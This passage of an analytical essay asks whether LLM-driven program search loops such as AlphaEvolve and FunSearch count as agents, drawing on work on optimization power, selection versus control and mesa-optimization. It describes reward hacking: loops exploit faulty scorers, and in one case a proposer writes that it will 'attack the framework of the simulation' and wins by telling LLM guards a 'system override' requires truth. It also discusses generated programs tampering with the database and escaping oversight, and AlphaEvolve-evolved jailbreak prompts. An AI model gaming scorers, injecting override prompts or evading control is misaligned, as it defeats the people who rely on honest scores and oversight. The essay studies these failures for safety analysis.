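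The results also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the loops led by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and by 1% to 7% in circle packing, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they led by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks and by 53% to 59% on the broadcast task. All three models are small and date from 2025, and a stronger proposer might need feedback less or make better use of it. The comparison also ended when the samples ran out, when sampling had leveled off but the loops were still improving.

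*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found even less benefit from elaborate loops. It compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine.

They also tried a method that falls between the two. The model writes a batch of programs, and the prompts for the next batch include some of them, chosen at random from the ones that ran, regardless of score. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. Compared with independent sampling, it did better on four problems, equally well on three and worse on two. At least some of the benefit of memory may therefore come from including earlier attempts in the prompt, whether or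 not they scored well. Nine problems are too few to be sure, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each.

The two simple methods differed more clearly in ten machine learning competitions. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search loop built for such competitions, in only two, while the method that used randomly chosen earlier programs did so in six. But on ten difficult optimization problems, where each method was limited to 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

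In a smaller comparison, *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve against independent sampling, with 200 programs each. On one of its two tasks, a single long run outperformed independent sampling by a factor of 1.15 and two runs of half the length by a factor of 1.23. The two shorter runs therefore did worse than independent sampling, which uses no feedback. This suggests that the result depended heavily on luck. The formula also helps explain why prompting alone soon leveled off in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, since going from 16 independent samples to 64 adds only two bits.

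Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up the search could matter more than which method they chose. On an uncertainty inequality problem, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem to search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual advice, but in only one of three with a minimal description.

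Neither improvement would increase the measured optimization power if the baseline were the same model with the same prompt and scorer, because the baseline would improve too. Measuring the researchers' contribution requires a baseline that leaves out their choices.

### High optimization power without an agent

Optimization power measures how small the target is, regardless of how hard it is to find. A program that tries all sixteen four-bit strings in order will find 1111 and get the full 4 bits. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one commenter objected to the measure because exhaustive search gets the highest possible score if it has enough time. Another compared a program that subtracts numbers with one that solves hard logic puzzles. If we choose the problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either one, the two programs get the same number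 of bits.

Yudkowsky, too, required more than a high score to justify the intentional stance. Attributing a goal to the system must also shorten the description of what happens, and no better description can exist that doesn't mention optimization. By this standard, a sampler that averages 13.8 bits isn't an agent, because the description "it draws 8,000 programs and keeps the one with the highest number" is enough to predict how well it will do.

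A low score doesn't rule out an agent. The perfect proposer scores zero bits when its own output is the baseline, and a capable agent in a hostile environment may achieve very little. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if any optimizer in that situation would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was present. This holds even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

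Alex Altair, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, says that optimization means moving up a ranking of outcomes, so it requires only the ranking. An agent also has to choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose five outcomes are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action leads to B 30% of the time and D 70% of the time, while another leads to A 40% of the time and E 60%. The ranking doesn't determine which action is better. The agent also needs to know how much better E is than D, and how much worse A is than B.

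Altair therefore doesn't count natural selection as an agent, or gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. When another commenter asked whether gradient descent would be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, Altair replied that they used the word differently from him. The two definitions also give different results for the toy loop with the blind proposer. It passes Kenton and colleagues' test when the observer models a whole run, but no part of it compares gambles, since its selection rule is applied only after both scores are known.

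A language-model proposer faces such gambles. It can make a small edit that will probably help a little, or rewrite the program in a way that will probably fail but might help a great deal. Which is better depends on the value of the possible gains and how many attempts remain. We can't tell from the number of bits the loop achieves whether the model's choices depend on either factor.

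## What does the loop reliably reach, and do disturbances stop it?

Optimization power describes where a search ended. It doesn't show whether the loop got there by luck or would have reached the same result from almost any starting point. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) captures this difference by defining an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley is a simple example, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes.

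Another example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. Someone can overwrite the guess while the program runs, and it will still reach 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. Bouncing billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. Retargetability is how easily a tiny change would redirect the system to a different target. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it optimizes. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic, but a tree is not, because it has no separate part that makes the rest grow.

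Cases like the tree lead Flint not to look for an optimizer inside the system. A person needs a liver to earn money, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Asking whether the proposer is the optimizer may have no answer for the same reason. We can still ask which part brings the loop back after a particular disturbance.

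A search loop is more like the robot than the tree. The stored programs correspond to the vase, and the proposer, scorer and selection rule correspond to the robot. Damaging one stored program has little effect on the loop, but reversing a comparison in the selection rule makes the loop favor programs with worse scores. The loop is also easy to retarget. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, each of which usually took a few hours at most to set up. Flint suggests that a system may be close to what we mean by an agent if we can change its target without making it less robust.

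### What the target set contains

In the toy loop, the target set is the single program 1111. With the blind proposer, the basin contains all sixteen programs, because every program except 1111 can be improved by flipping at least one of its bits, and the selection rule never replaces a program with a worse one.

The selection rule couldn't do this alone. Flint discusses a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't make an optimizing system, because water already outside doesn't go back in. The selection rule similarly stops the score from falling, but only a new proposal can raise it.

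For a real loop, someone has to decide what score counts as reaching the target. If only record cap sets count, FunSearch rarely reaches the target. If any improvement on a trivial starting program counts, nearly every run probably succeeds, but the target is so large that we learn little from a run reaching it. Many scores also have no known maximum. Flint faces the same problem with a person trying to get rich. A bank balance has no upper limit, so that system has a direction but no end point.

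Some starting programs lie outside the basin from which the loop reaches good programs. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a run of 500 proposals that began from a program built on a different principle from the good ones. A candidate needed a score of 45 to pass the first test, and the best scored 6.2. Only programs that passed could enter the database, so the loop couldn't build on partial improvements.

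The search can also lose direction when the score doesn't reflect partial progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a mathematician who was looking for a construction that used as few hyperplanes as possible. The score didn't show whether a failed attempt was close to working, so the loop kept trying new ideas without guidance. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit to constructions that almost worked, so that the loop could improve gradually.

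### Deleting the best program

The toy database holds only one program, so deleting it leaves the loop with nothing to modify. If someone instead overwrites 1111 with 0000, the loop gets back to 1111 after an average of 8.3 proposals with the blind proposer and 4.75 with the informed one.

A real database also contains relatives of the best program. The memory-saving search used OpenEvolve, which keeps the best program in each cell of each island and regularly copies programs between islands. The search would probably regain most of the lost score quickly, because the selection rule had kept those relatives. This prediction is based on reasoning, not an experiment.

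Regaining the rest depends on the proposer. In the closest published evidence, Pelleriti and colleagues found that repeating the prompts behind record programs typically gave lower scores, so the loop might need many attempts to match a lost record. FunSearch's routine deletions are a weaker test of recovery because they always spare the islands with the best programs.

### Replacing the proposer

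A standard proposer stores nothing between calls, so its replacement can use everything in the database. If the blind proposer replaces the informed one after the toy loop has reached 0111, the last step takes an average of four proposals instead of 1.25. If the new proposer only adds zeros, the selection rule preserves the earlier gain, but the loop stays at 0111 forever.

Georgiev and colleagues compared cheap and expensive models as proposers on a problem about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. Runs with a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as runs with an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap ones occasionally, perhaps because the cheap models added variety.

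The mixed runs show that the loop can tolerate frequent changes of proposer, but they don't test a sudden, permanent swap. Such a swap would probably change how quickly scores improve and how high they get, but the scorer would still determine which programs count as better. A system such as AgenticEvolve would lose more from a swap, because its models keep conversation histories that a replacement might not inherit.

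### Adding noise to the scorer

If noise makes the toy selection rule keep the lower-scoring program 10% of the time, the loop occasionally leaves 1111 and has to return. With the blind proposer, each bit is a one 90% of the time in the long run, so the program is 1111 about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The informed proposer repairs each mistake sooner, which raises the figure to 87.5%. Both the selection rule and the proposer contribute to the recovery.

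This calculation assumes that the scorer rates both programs again for each comparison. In a loop that stores its scores, a single scoring error can do as much harm as an outdated score. For example, if the scorer mistakenly gives 0111 a 5, no child can beat it.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Training one involves some randomness, so the same design can get different scores. The researchers believe a large early improvement came from selecting lucky results, and they reduced this noise by having the scorer train each design several times.

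Over about 2,500 designs, the search still closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible performance. But the loop did not correct the noise itself. The researchers recognized the problem and changed the scorer.

### Halting the process

The loop does not restart itself after it is halted. For a computer running an optimization algorithm, Flint's basin includes only states in which the computer works and is running the algorithm, so halting the process moves the system out of the basin. A person can restart the loop from where it stopped if the database survives.

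AlphaEvolve's users routinely stop and restart their searches. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, eleven mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments in three months. They often launched a short exploratory run, watched how it developed and then started a modified version.

A standard loop isn't designed to reward resistance to being stopped. The usual scorer rates programs, and a program doesn't get a higher score because the search continues after it. But a carelessly designed scorer could reward interference with the machines. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to find prompts that would get past a model's safeguards. Some early runs favored prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scorer counted a missing response as a success. The researchers fixed this by counting missing responses as failures.

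### High scores for the wrong thing

The server crashes raised the score without achieving what the researchers wanted. Georgiev and colleagues had a similar problem in their first project with AlphaEvolve, when they asked for a mathematical function and scored it by numerical integration, which estimates an area from a limited number of points. The loop reliably converged on functions that exploited the scorer. It "always eventually" proposed one irregular enough to make the estimate wrong and the score impossibly high. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that its first few runs also cheated, by using signals that merely tracked how far a geometric process had gone.

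A scorer can misdirect the search even when the result has no obvious flaw. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile grids of every size but scored it only on sizes that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those sizes, but one of its programs performed inconsistently on the others. Selection could not favor a more general program because the scorer never tested the other sizes.

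In another of their experiments, the proposer clearly contributed to the exploit. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that questioned three guards, played by cheap language models, and then chose one of three doors. It soon found a logically perfect strategy that should have earned $110 every time, but the strategy averaged only $83 because the guards often misunderstood its convoluted questions.

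AlphaEvolve first tried simpler wording. Then the proposer wrote that it would "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The winning program told the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, and earned the full $110. The loop overcame an unreliable scorer by breaking the puzzle's rules. The other exploits could have begun as accidents, but here the proposer's written plan is evidence that it was trying to raise the score.

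Exploits can also drive out good programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. Something similar happened in a 1,500-proposal run of the memory-saving search. At proposal 1,073, the loop found a program that scored within about half a point of the best design's 91.2. Programs that had altered code outside the editable region then displaced it. The loop did not recover the program because it had no way to detect that the lower-scoring program was better.

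Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, uses a separate agent to inspect each program and remove suspected exploits from the pool of parents. In Flint's terms, this changes the target set to high-scoring programs that also pass inspection.

Selection also doesn't act on features that don't affect the score. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so they can become stranger while its performance improves. Late in the probe search, the best programs contained strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues suspect the cause was one of their own prompts, which asked for an idea that was "crazy with a capital C". The program from the end of the run had a weighted test error of 2.53%, lower than the 2.87% of an earlier program and the 3.53% of the starting design.

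### Different runs end in different places

The transaction-scheduling task that Oved and colleagues used shows how much the outcome can vary. A program had to schedule 100 transactions in each of three workloads, and a shorter total running time earned a higher score. The scorer checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 100 were there.

| Loop | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled | Total running time |
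|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 | 227 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | About 255 of 300 | About 200 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 | 46 |

Two of the forty AdaEvolve runs scheduled only one transaction per workload. This raised the best score to about four times any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program used the same flaw more subtly, omitting about 45 of one workload's transactions.

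The exploit also distorted the averages. AdaEvolve's runs averaged 4,766, ahead of EvoX's 4,255 and OpenEvolve's 4,229. If both extreme runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

These programs scored well without doing what the designers wanted. But 38 of the 40 AdaEvolve runs didn't find the one-transaction trick, so these results don't show that the loop reliably reaches the highest score the scorer allows. Nor do a few runs without an exploit show that a scorer is safe. If 5% of runs find an exploit, there is about an 86% chance that three runs will all miss it.

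The runs agree more closely on the server task. EvoX averaged 26.254 and its best run scored 26.256, so nearly all its runs must have ended at almost the same score. A higher score was possible, since AdaEvolve reached 26.788. On the broadcast task, however, EvoX's best run scored 53% higher than its average. A loop can therefore converge reliably on a score below the best achievable, or reach a very good score only occasionally.

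Flint's definition allows some variation. A tree that loses a branch grows into a different shape but still reaches its full size. Similarly, two runs that produce different programs can both reach the target if the programs score high enough.

Other runs may have stopped too soon. Starting from 0011, the toy loop with the blind proposer has a 34% chance of not reaching 1111 within six proposals, but less than a 1% chance of not reaching it within twenty. Flint suggests that the definition could include a time limit to allow for this. Within the time limits people use, real loops often improve on their starting programs, but they reliably reach the best known result only on some tasks.

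### Does an agent also need to learn?

A review of *The ground of optimization* argues that the part of the definition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance continues from a new starting point. On this view, the four disturbances above test where the basin ends.

The reviewer's main objection is that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer defines agency as optimization plus learning, so an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer considers this ability essential for identifying risks from AI, since bacteria also optimize for infection but pose a very different kind of problem.

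The toy loop can do a little of what the reviewer asks. It can cope with an unknown world, but only if small improvements lead to the target. Suppose the scorer counts how many bits of a program match a hidden four-bit pattern. Starting from 0011, the loop with the blind proposer can find any of the sixteen patterns, in 5.6 proposals on average. If instead 1111 scores 4, 0011 scores 3 and everything else scores 0, the loop never leaves 0011, because flipping any one bit lowers the score to 0.

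Georgiev and colleagues' 67 examples show that a real loop can handle far more varied problems. Within a run, its database accumulates information about what the scorer rewards. In the standard design, though, each new problem starts with a new database and the proposer's weights stay the same, so the loop doesn't get better at solving problems from one run to the next. It meets the reviewer's condition if an agent only has to learn about one unknown scorer at a time, but not if an agent must carry what it learns from one problem to another.

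One commenter on Flint's essay imagined a large model trained only to predict data, and an interface that consults it to carry out tasks. The two might form an optimizing system together even if neither was one alone. Another commenter, who had proposed a definition of optimizing AI based on Flint's, agreed that the definition was meant to apply to the whole system.

The toy loop with the blind proposer fits this description well. If the selection rule keeps every child, the program wanders at random and is 1111 one-sixteenth of the time in the long run. Without a proposer, the selection rule has nothing to choose from. The informed proposer depends less on selection, since it usually reaches 1111 even if the loop keeps every child.

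A good enough proposer wouldn't need the loop, because it could write the best program on its first call. As another commenter objected, Flint's definition doesn't cover a method that calculates the answer in one step, because it requires a system to move toward its target over time.

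## Is picking the best candidate the same as acting toward a goal?

A heat-seeking missile and a program that tests a million designs can both hit a very small target, but the missile gets only one flight, while the program can discard every design except the best. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski calls the program's method selection and the missile's control, and argues that using "optimizer" for both leads people to make mistakes.

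### Many tries or a single course

Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly builds a candidate and evaluates it. It can build any candidate, earlier candidates don't affect how good later ones are, and only the final output matters. None of this is true of a controller. A guided missile, for example, uses sensor readings to adjust its course, each adjustment affects what it can do next, and the full result is available only when it's too late to change anything.

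Controllers range from simple to sophisticated. A thermostat corrects the temperature whenever it drifts. Demski compares a plant to a very complex thermostat with no apparent target written inside it. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but it probably calculates its course from formulas without searching. A chess program is a controller because every move in a real game counts. However, it chooses each move by selection, examining many possible continuations. Demski thinks systems start to seem like agents somewhere before the chess program in this range, so on this view a system could be an agent without searching.

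The search loop as a whole is a selection process. A bad program wastes some computing time but does the loop no other harm. The selection rule by itself can only sort the programs it receives. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes markets in the same way. It argues that "at some point, someone has to do some real thinking," because markets can compare offers but can't create them.

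The proposer is closer to a controller. Each call returns one program, and in the standard design the model can't run the program before committing to it. Demski points out that a search turns into control as testing takes more resources, because the search has to rely on fewer, better guesses. When testing takes almost no resources, the search can check every candidate, so searching sixteen programs doesn't require a clever proposer. Cleverness matters much more when each test means training a classifier several times, as in Kramár and colleagues' probe search.

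Any good search also contains a controller that chooses what to test next. Each test uses up resources that the search can't recover, so these choices matter as a missile's do. In the toy loop, the blind and informed proposers differ only in how they make these choices. Both get the loop to 1111, but the informed one needs 3.5 fewer proposals on average. The two loops select equally well, so this difference measures how much better the informed proposer steers. In a real loop, the selection rule also does some of the steering, because it chooses the parents.

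Demski doesn't claim that the boundary between selection and control is sharp. One way to draw it is to ask whether only the end result matters or every step does. Natural selection is hard to classify this way, because it is plainly selection but never produces a final result. Demski also considers whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. A user with money for only one run might reasonably treat the whole run as a single course of events.

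### Optimizers that produce optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition covers selection only, and it depends on the algorithm the system runs, regardless of how its behavior looks from outside. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer by this definition either, although the person who designed it was.

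The search loop fits this definition almost exactly, with programs as the options and the scorer as the objective. A script that tries all sixteen strings in order also fits it, which is a good reason not to treat "optimizer" as another word for "agent". Hubinger and colleagues don't equate the two either, and generally think of the outer search as a straightforward algorithm.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" is mainly about what such a search produces. It calls the outer search the base optimizer. If the base optimizer finds a model that itself runs a search, the paper calls that model a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the base optimizer's. In the paper's example, training rewards a system for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors are red. The system might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training scores would be the same either way.

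Among programs found by a search loop, the string 1111 has a purpose but no goal, because it doesn't search for anything. FunSearch's cap set program is a less obvious case. Its skeleton is a crude search, but people wrote it, and the loop supplied only the priorities that guide it. Hubinger and colleagues call this arrangement "hard-coded optimization". The priorities also happened to lead to a large set in the cases the scorer tested, but they don't measure the set's size.

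Many of AlphaEvolve's programs search for mathematical constructions until their time runs out, so they are optimizers by this definition. They are mesa-optimizers only if the search arose because it helped with some other task. Hubinger and colleagues use the term meta-optimization for cases where the task itself is to produce a good search method. If the task is only to find a good construction, and the loop produces a program that searches for one, that would be mesa-optimization. Such a program could also search for the wrong thing. For example, if the exact objective is slow to calculate, the program might use a quick estimate that agrees with the scorer on every test case but not elsewhere.

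Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to show when a learned search is worth having. Suppose a task has *N* instances, each of which needs a completely different solution, and the base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization power to spend. It can spend *f*(*x*) bits on finding a program whose own search contributes *x* bits to every instance. It has to divide whatever is left among the instances, so each one gets

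(P − f(x)) / N + x bits.

Suppose *P* = 20, which is about what the best of a million independent samples achieves, and each bit of search ability takes two bits to find, so *f*(*x*) = 2*x*. With one instance, the total is 20 − *x*, which is highest when the program doesn't search. With ten instances, the total is 2 + 0.8*x*, which is highest when all 20 bits go into finding search ability. Every instance then gets 10 bits instead of 2.

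By this reasoning, a loop looking for one cap set in a fixed dimension has less need for a program that searches than a loop whose program must schedule many unfamiliar workloads. FunSearch favors short programs, which may encourage search because a short search procedure can replace a long list of special cases. But it also discards programs that run too long, and Hubinger and colleagues expect time penalties to discourage learned search.

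Evolved optimizers are easier to inspect than the neural networks that worried Hubinger and colleagues. In 2019 they thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, because people could see so little of how networks work. A program from a search loop is source code, so a reader can often find the search inside it and see what it maximizes.

### Reasons that nobody had

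Biologists had a similar dispute about natural selection long before anyone built a search loop. *Natural selection according to Darwin* says that Darwin habitually wrote as if natural selection were an intelligent agent, describing it as scrutinizing every variation and "rejecting that which is bad".

Dennett defends this way of talking. Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches, and the predator follows them away from the chicks. There is a good reason for the trick, but it takes several steps to work out, and the bird hasn't done so. In a 1983 passage that von Bülow (2014) quotes in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, Dennett answers the question of who did: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." The reason explains why the behavior evolved, even though nobody ever had it in mind.

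Search loops produce reasons of this kind. FunSearch's symmetrical cap set program may have survived because the symmetry helped it build a large set, and perhaps nobody had thought of that reason until the researchers read the code. If the proposer were blind, we could be certain of this. But FunSearch's proposer is a language model, which might have partly represented why the symmetry would help, and AlphaEvolve's proposer sometimes writes down the ideas behind its changes.

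The philosopher Samir Okasha separates treating organisms as agents from treating selection itself as one. We treat an organism as an agent when we say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha's 2018 book, Okasha thinks this is justified when an organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal. He thinks treating selection as an agent is often unjustified. Natural selection doesn't always produce adaptations, and no general theorem shows that it maximizes fitness. Models in which it does maximize fitness depend on restrictive assumptions.

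Dennett and von Bülow give other reasons for doubt. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett accepts that selection can only filter variations, and that these don't arise because they would be useful. Von Bülow adds that evolution makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping, which would be strange behavior for a single agent. Only some of these doubts apply to a search loop.

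| Ground for doubt | Natural selection | Search loop with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No single aim | It improves both predator and prey | The scorer sets one aim, though rules that protect variety dilute it |
| No guarantee of reaching a maximum | No general theorem | No guarantee either, since the loop can get stuck |
| Blind variation | Mutations don't anticipate what will help | The proposer can favor changes that are likely to help |
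| No foresight | It can't accept a loss now for a later gain | The selection rule keeps weaker programs, but its designers did the planning |

A deliberately written scorer makes the loop's aim clear, but it also lets us credit that aim to the person who wrote the scorer instead of to the loop. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about dog breeding in *The Selfish Machine*. Once we know that breeders like floppy ears, it adds nothing to say that the genes of cocker spaniels cunningly manipulate breeders by producing them. In the same way, the user's choice of scorer already explains why high-scoring programs survive.

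Informed variation is a bigger change. It matters more than selection to whether the process acts toward a goal, because only the proposer can anticipate a candidate's score, while the selection rule applies after scoring. Boudry and Friederich consider variation less important than who controls selection, which is right if the question is which traits will survive. Dennett sees the contrast between evolution and an engineer as a matter of degree, since some engineers habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them, and nothing guarantees that the right one will. A loop becomes more like an engineer as its proposer gets better at guessing what will work.

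Von Bülow mainly argues that we can explain natural selection without attributing beliefs to it. Selection acts on a trait across many individuals and generations, so its mistakes almost never last. We can therefore say that it favored good eyesight because good eyesight helps, without adding that it "believed" so. This works less well for a loop that stores its scores. If the toy loop has stored a mistaken 5 for 0111, it will reject 1111, and anyone who looks only at the true scores will predict the wrong outcome. The stored 5 acts partly like a false belief, but we can explain the mistake just as well by saying that the loop uses the stored number.

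Von Bülow proposes a simpler "selection stance" for such processes and mentions that it could also be used for genetic algorithms. The observer assumes only that the process keeps selecting for some quality and will eventually find candidates with a lot of it. This is enough for the toy loop with the blind proposer. Von Bülow doubts that it is enough for the spread of ideas among people, because too much depends on what happens inside creative minds. Similarly, the selection stance doesn't explain where a language-model proposer's good guesses come from.

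The case for treating the finished program as an agent is mixed. Most of its parts may be there because they raised the score, but some, such as the strange comments in the probe search, were kept only because they appeared alongside useful parts. Wilson thinks unity of purpose comes in degrees and that even human agents lack complete unity, so a few stray comments needn't count against a program. Okasha also cites flexible behavior as a reason to treat organisms as agents, and a fixed string like 1111 has none.

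In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) note that explaining behavior by goals can be briefer and take less computation than explaining it by algorithms. This is an advantage with an animal, whose algorithm nobody can write down. It is less of an advantage with AlphaEvolve, whose algorithm, apart from the language model, takes six lines of pseudocode.

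### Would a loop try to keep itself running?

Boudry and Friederich describe two arguments for expecting AI systems to preserve themselves and gather resources. One is that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal will tend to seek them. The other, which they attribute to Dan Hendrycks, is that competition will favor selfish AI systems just as natural selection favors selfish animals.

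More resources would help the toy loop, which often fails to reach 1111 if it stops early. But nothing in the loop represents this fact. The selection rule has no model of whether it will keep running, doesn't account for anything after the next score, and can only keep one program or the other.

Suppose running 0111 added four proposals to the budget. With four proposals left, the loop would have a 68% chance of reaching 1111 from 1011, but a 90% chance from 0111. A planner would choose 0111, but the selection rule ranks the two programs equally because both score 3.

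In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo listed six traits that contribute to goal-directed agency, each a matter of degree. The list helps show what a loop can lack even if it passes the weaker tests.

| Trait | Toy loop with the blind proposer | Standard loop with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | None | None in the selection rule; uncertain in the proposer |
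| Planning: considering many courses of action, including long ones | None | At most within a single proposer call |
| Consequentialism: judging plans by the value of their outcomes | Slight, since it compares results | Slight, since it compares results |
| Scale: taking distant and long-term effects into account | None | Only the effects that the scorer measures |
| Coherence: working as one toward the best plan | One criterion, but no plan | Several islands, and rules that protect variety |
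| Flexibility: adapting plans to new circumstances | It can follow a new scorer after a restart | It can handle many kinds of problem |

Ngo thinks a navigation app is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. The toy loop is at about that level. It can pass Kenton and colleagues' test and it fits Flint's definition, yet it has almost none of the traits that would give it a reason to seek power. Ngo argues that an agent seeks power as a means only if its goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power and it identifies and pursues power as a way to achieve them. A high score on one program is a very small goal, and the selection rule can't identify any way to achieve it.

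Ngo also notes that a group can be much more agentic than any of its members. The toy loop is a mild example, because it adapts to a new scorer even though neither of its parts does. But combining a blind proposer with a comparison of two numbers doesn't produce foresight. Any foresight in a standard loop has to come from the language model.

### When the candidates can act

The argument from competition doesn't require foresight. Animals evolved a drive to survive without anyone planning it, so perhaps programs in a database could too. Boudry and Friederich reply that this depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by deciding which ones have puppies, and a population stays domesticated as long as people make those decisions. Domesticated animals can still be dangerous, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

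The programs in a search loop are domesticated in this sense. The selection rule determines which ones become parents. A program's chances depend on scoring well, or on being different in a way that the designers chose to protect, and not on any goal of surviving.

This is only true if running a program does nothing except produce a score. The toy's strings of bits can't do anything else, but generated code may be able to write files, start other processes or use a network, depending on how well the scorer isolates it. If a program could access the database, it might raise its own stored score or delete competing programs, and the selection rule would then keep passing it to the proposer. FunSearch empties its weak islands every four hours, and a program that blocked this would outlast better ones. Boudry and Friederich call animals feral when they escape human control and breed on their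 own. A program like this would have gone partly feral, even though no part of the loop had that as a goal.

Selection could favor taking resources in the same accidental way. If a scorer rewards speed and doesn't limit the number of processor cores, programs that use more cores will tend to score higher. That wouldn't mean that the loop had a goal of acquiring computing power, and using extra cores during scoring does nothing to keep the search going afterward. Even so, whoever runs the machines can't use those cores for other work while the program is running.

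The proposer affects how likely such accidents are. Random edits would hardly ever produce working code that finds a database and changes an entry in it. A language model has been trained on a lot of code that does this, so it could write some without any plan to protect the program or the search. The knowledge of code that makes the loop efficient also makes these side effects more likely, so isolating the code matters more than it did for older evolutionary programs.

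## Does the language model bring goals of its own?

The language model is the only part of a standard search loop that could plan ahead. It also has tendencies from its training, some of which might work like goals. Researchers have tested language models for goal-directedness with toy blocks and mazes. Nobody has repeated those experiments on a program search, so any conclusion drawn from them about a model that proposes programs is an inference.

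### Ability and effort

A proposer that rarely improves its parent gets a low MEG, whether the task is too hard for it or it isn't making much effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has to achieve the goal it receives, and they measure it as

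GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

A model scores 1 if it performs as well as its capabilities allow, even if that performance is poor, and 0 if it does no better than random choice.

In the toy loop, the informed proposer's children of 0011 score 2.6 on average, compared with 2 for the blind proposer's and 3 for the perfect proposer's. If the informed proposer can always tell ones from zeros, its goal-directedness is (2.6 − 2) / (3 − 2), or 0.6. If it misreads bits so often that 2.6 is the best it can do, its goal-directedness is 1. Its MEG is 0.19 in both cases.

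It is difficult to find out what a model could do at full ability, so Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that they could split into parts. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks, using a measuring tool with a typical error of 10%. They told the model that repeated measurements would help. They also asked it, in a separate task, only for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They simulated 10,000 tower choices with errors of that size to estimate how well the model would do if it measured just as carefully when building. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, random actions sometimes replaced the model's own, and irrelevant Wikipedia excerpts appeared among the replies.

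Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when they needed the heights to build a tower than when measuring the height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure of goal-directedness captures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what it could have built.

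The results may not hold for current proposers. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and when Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length before acting, those models often made up the environment's replies.

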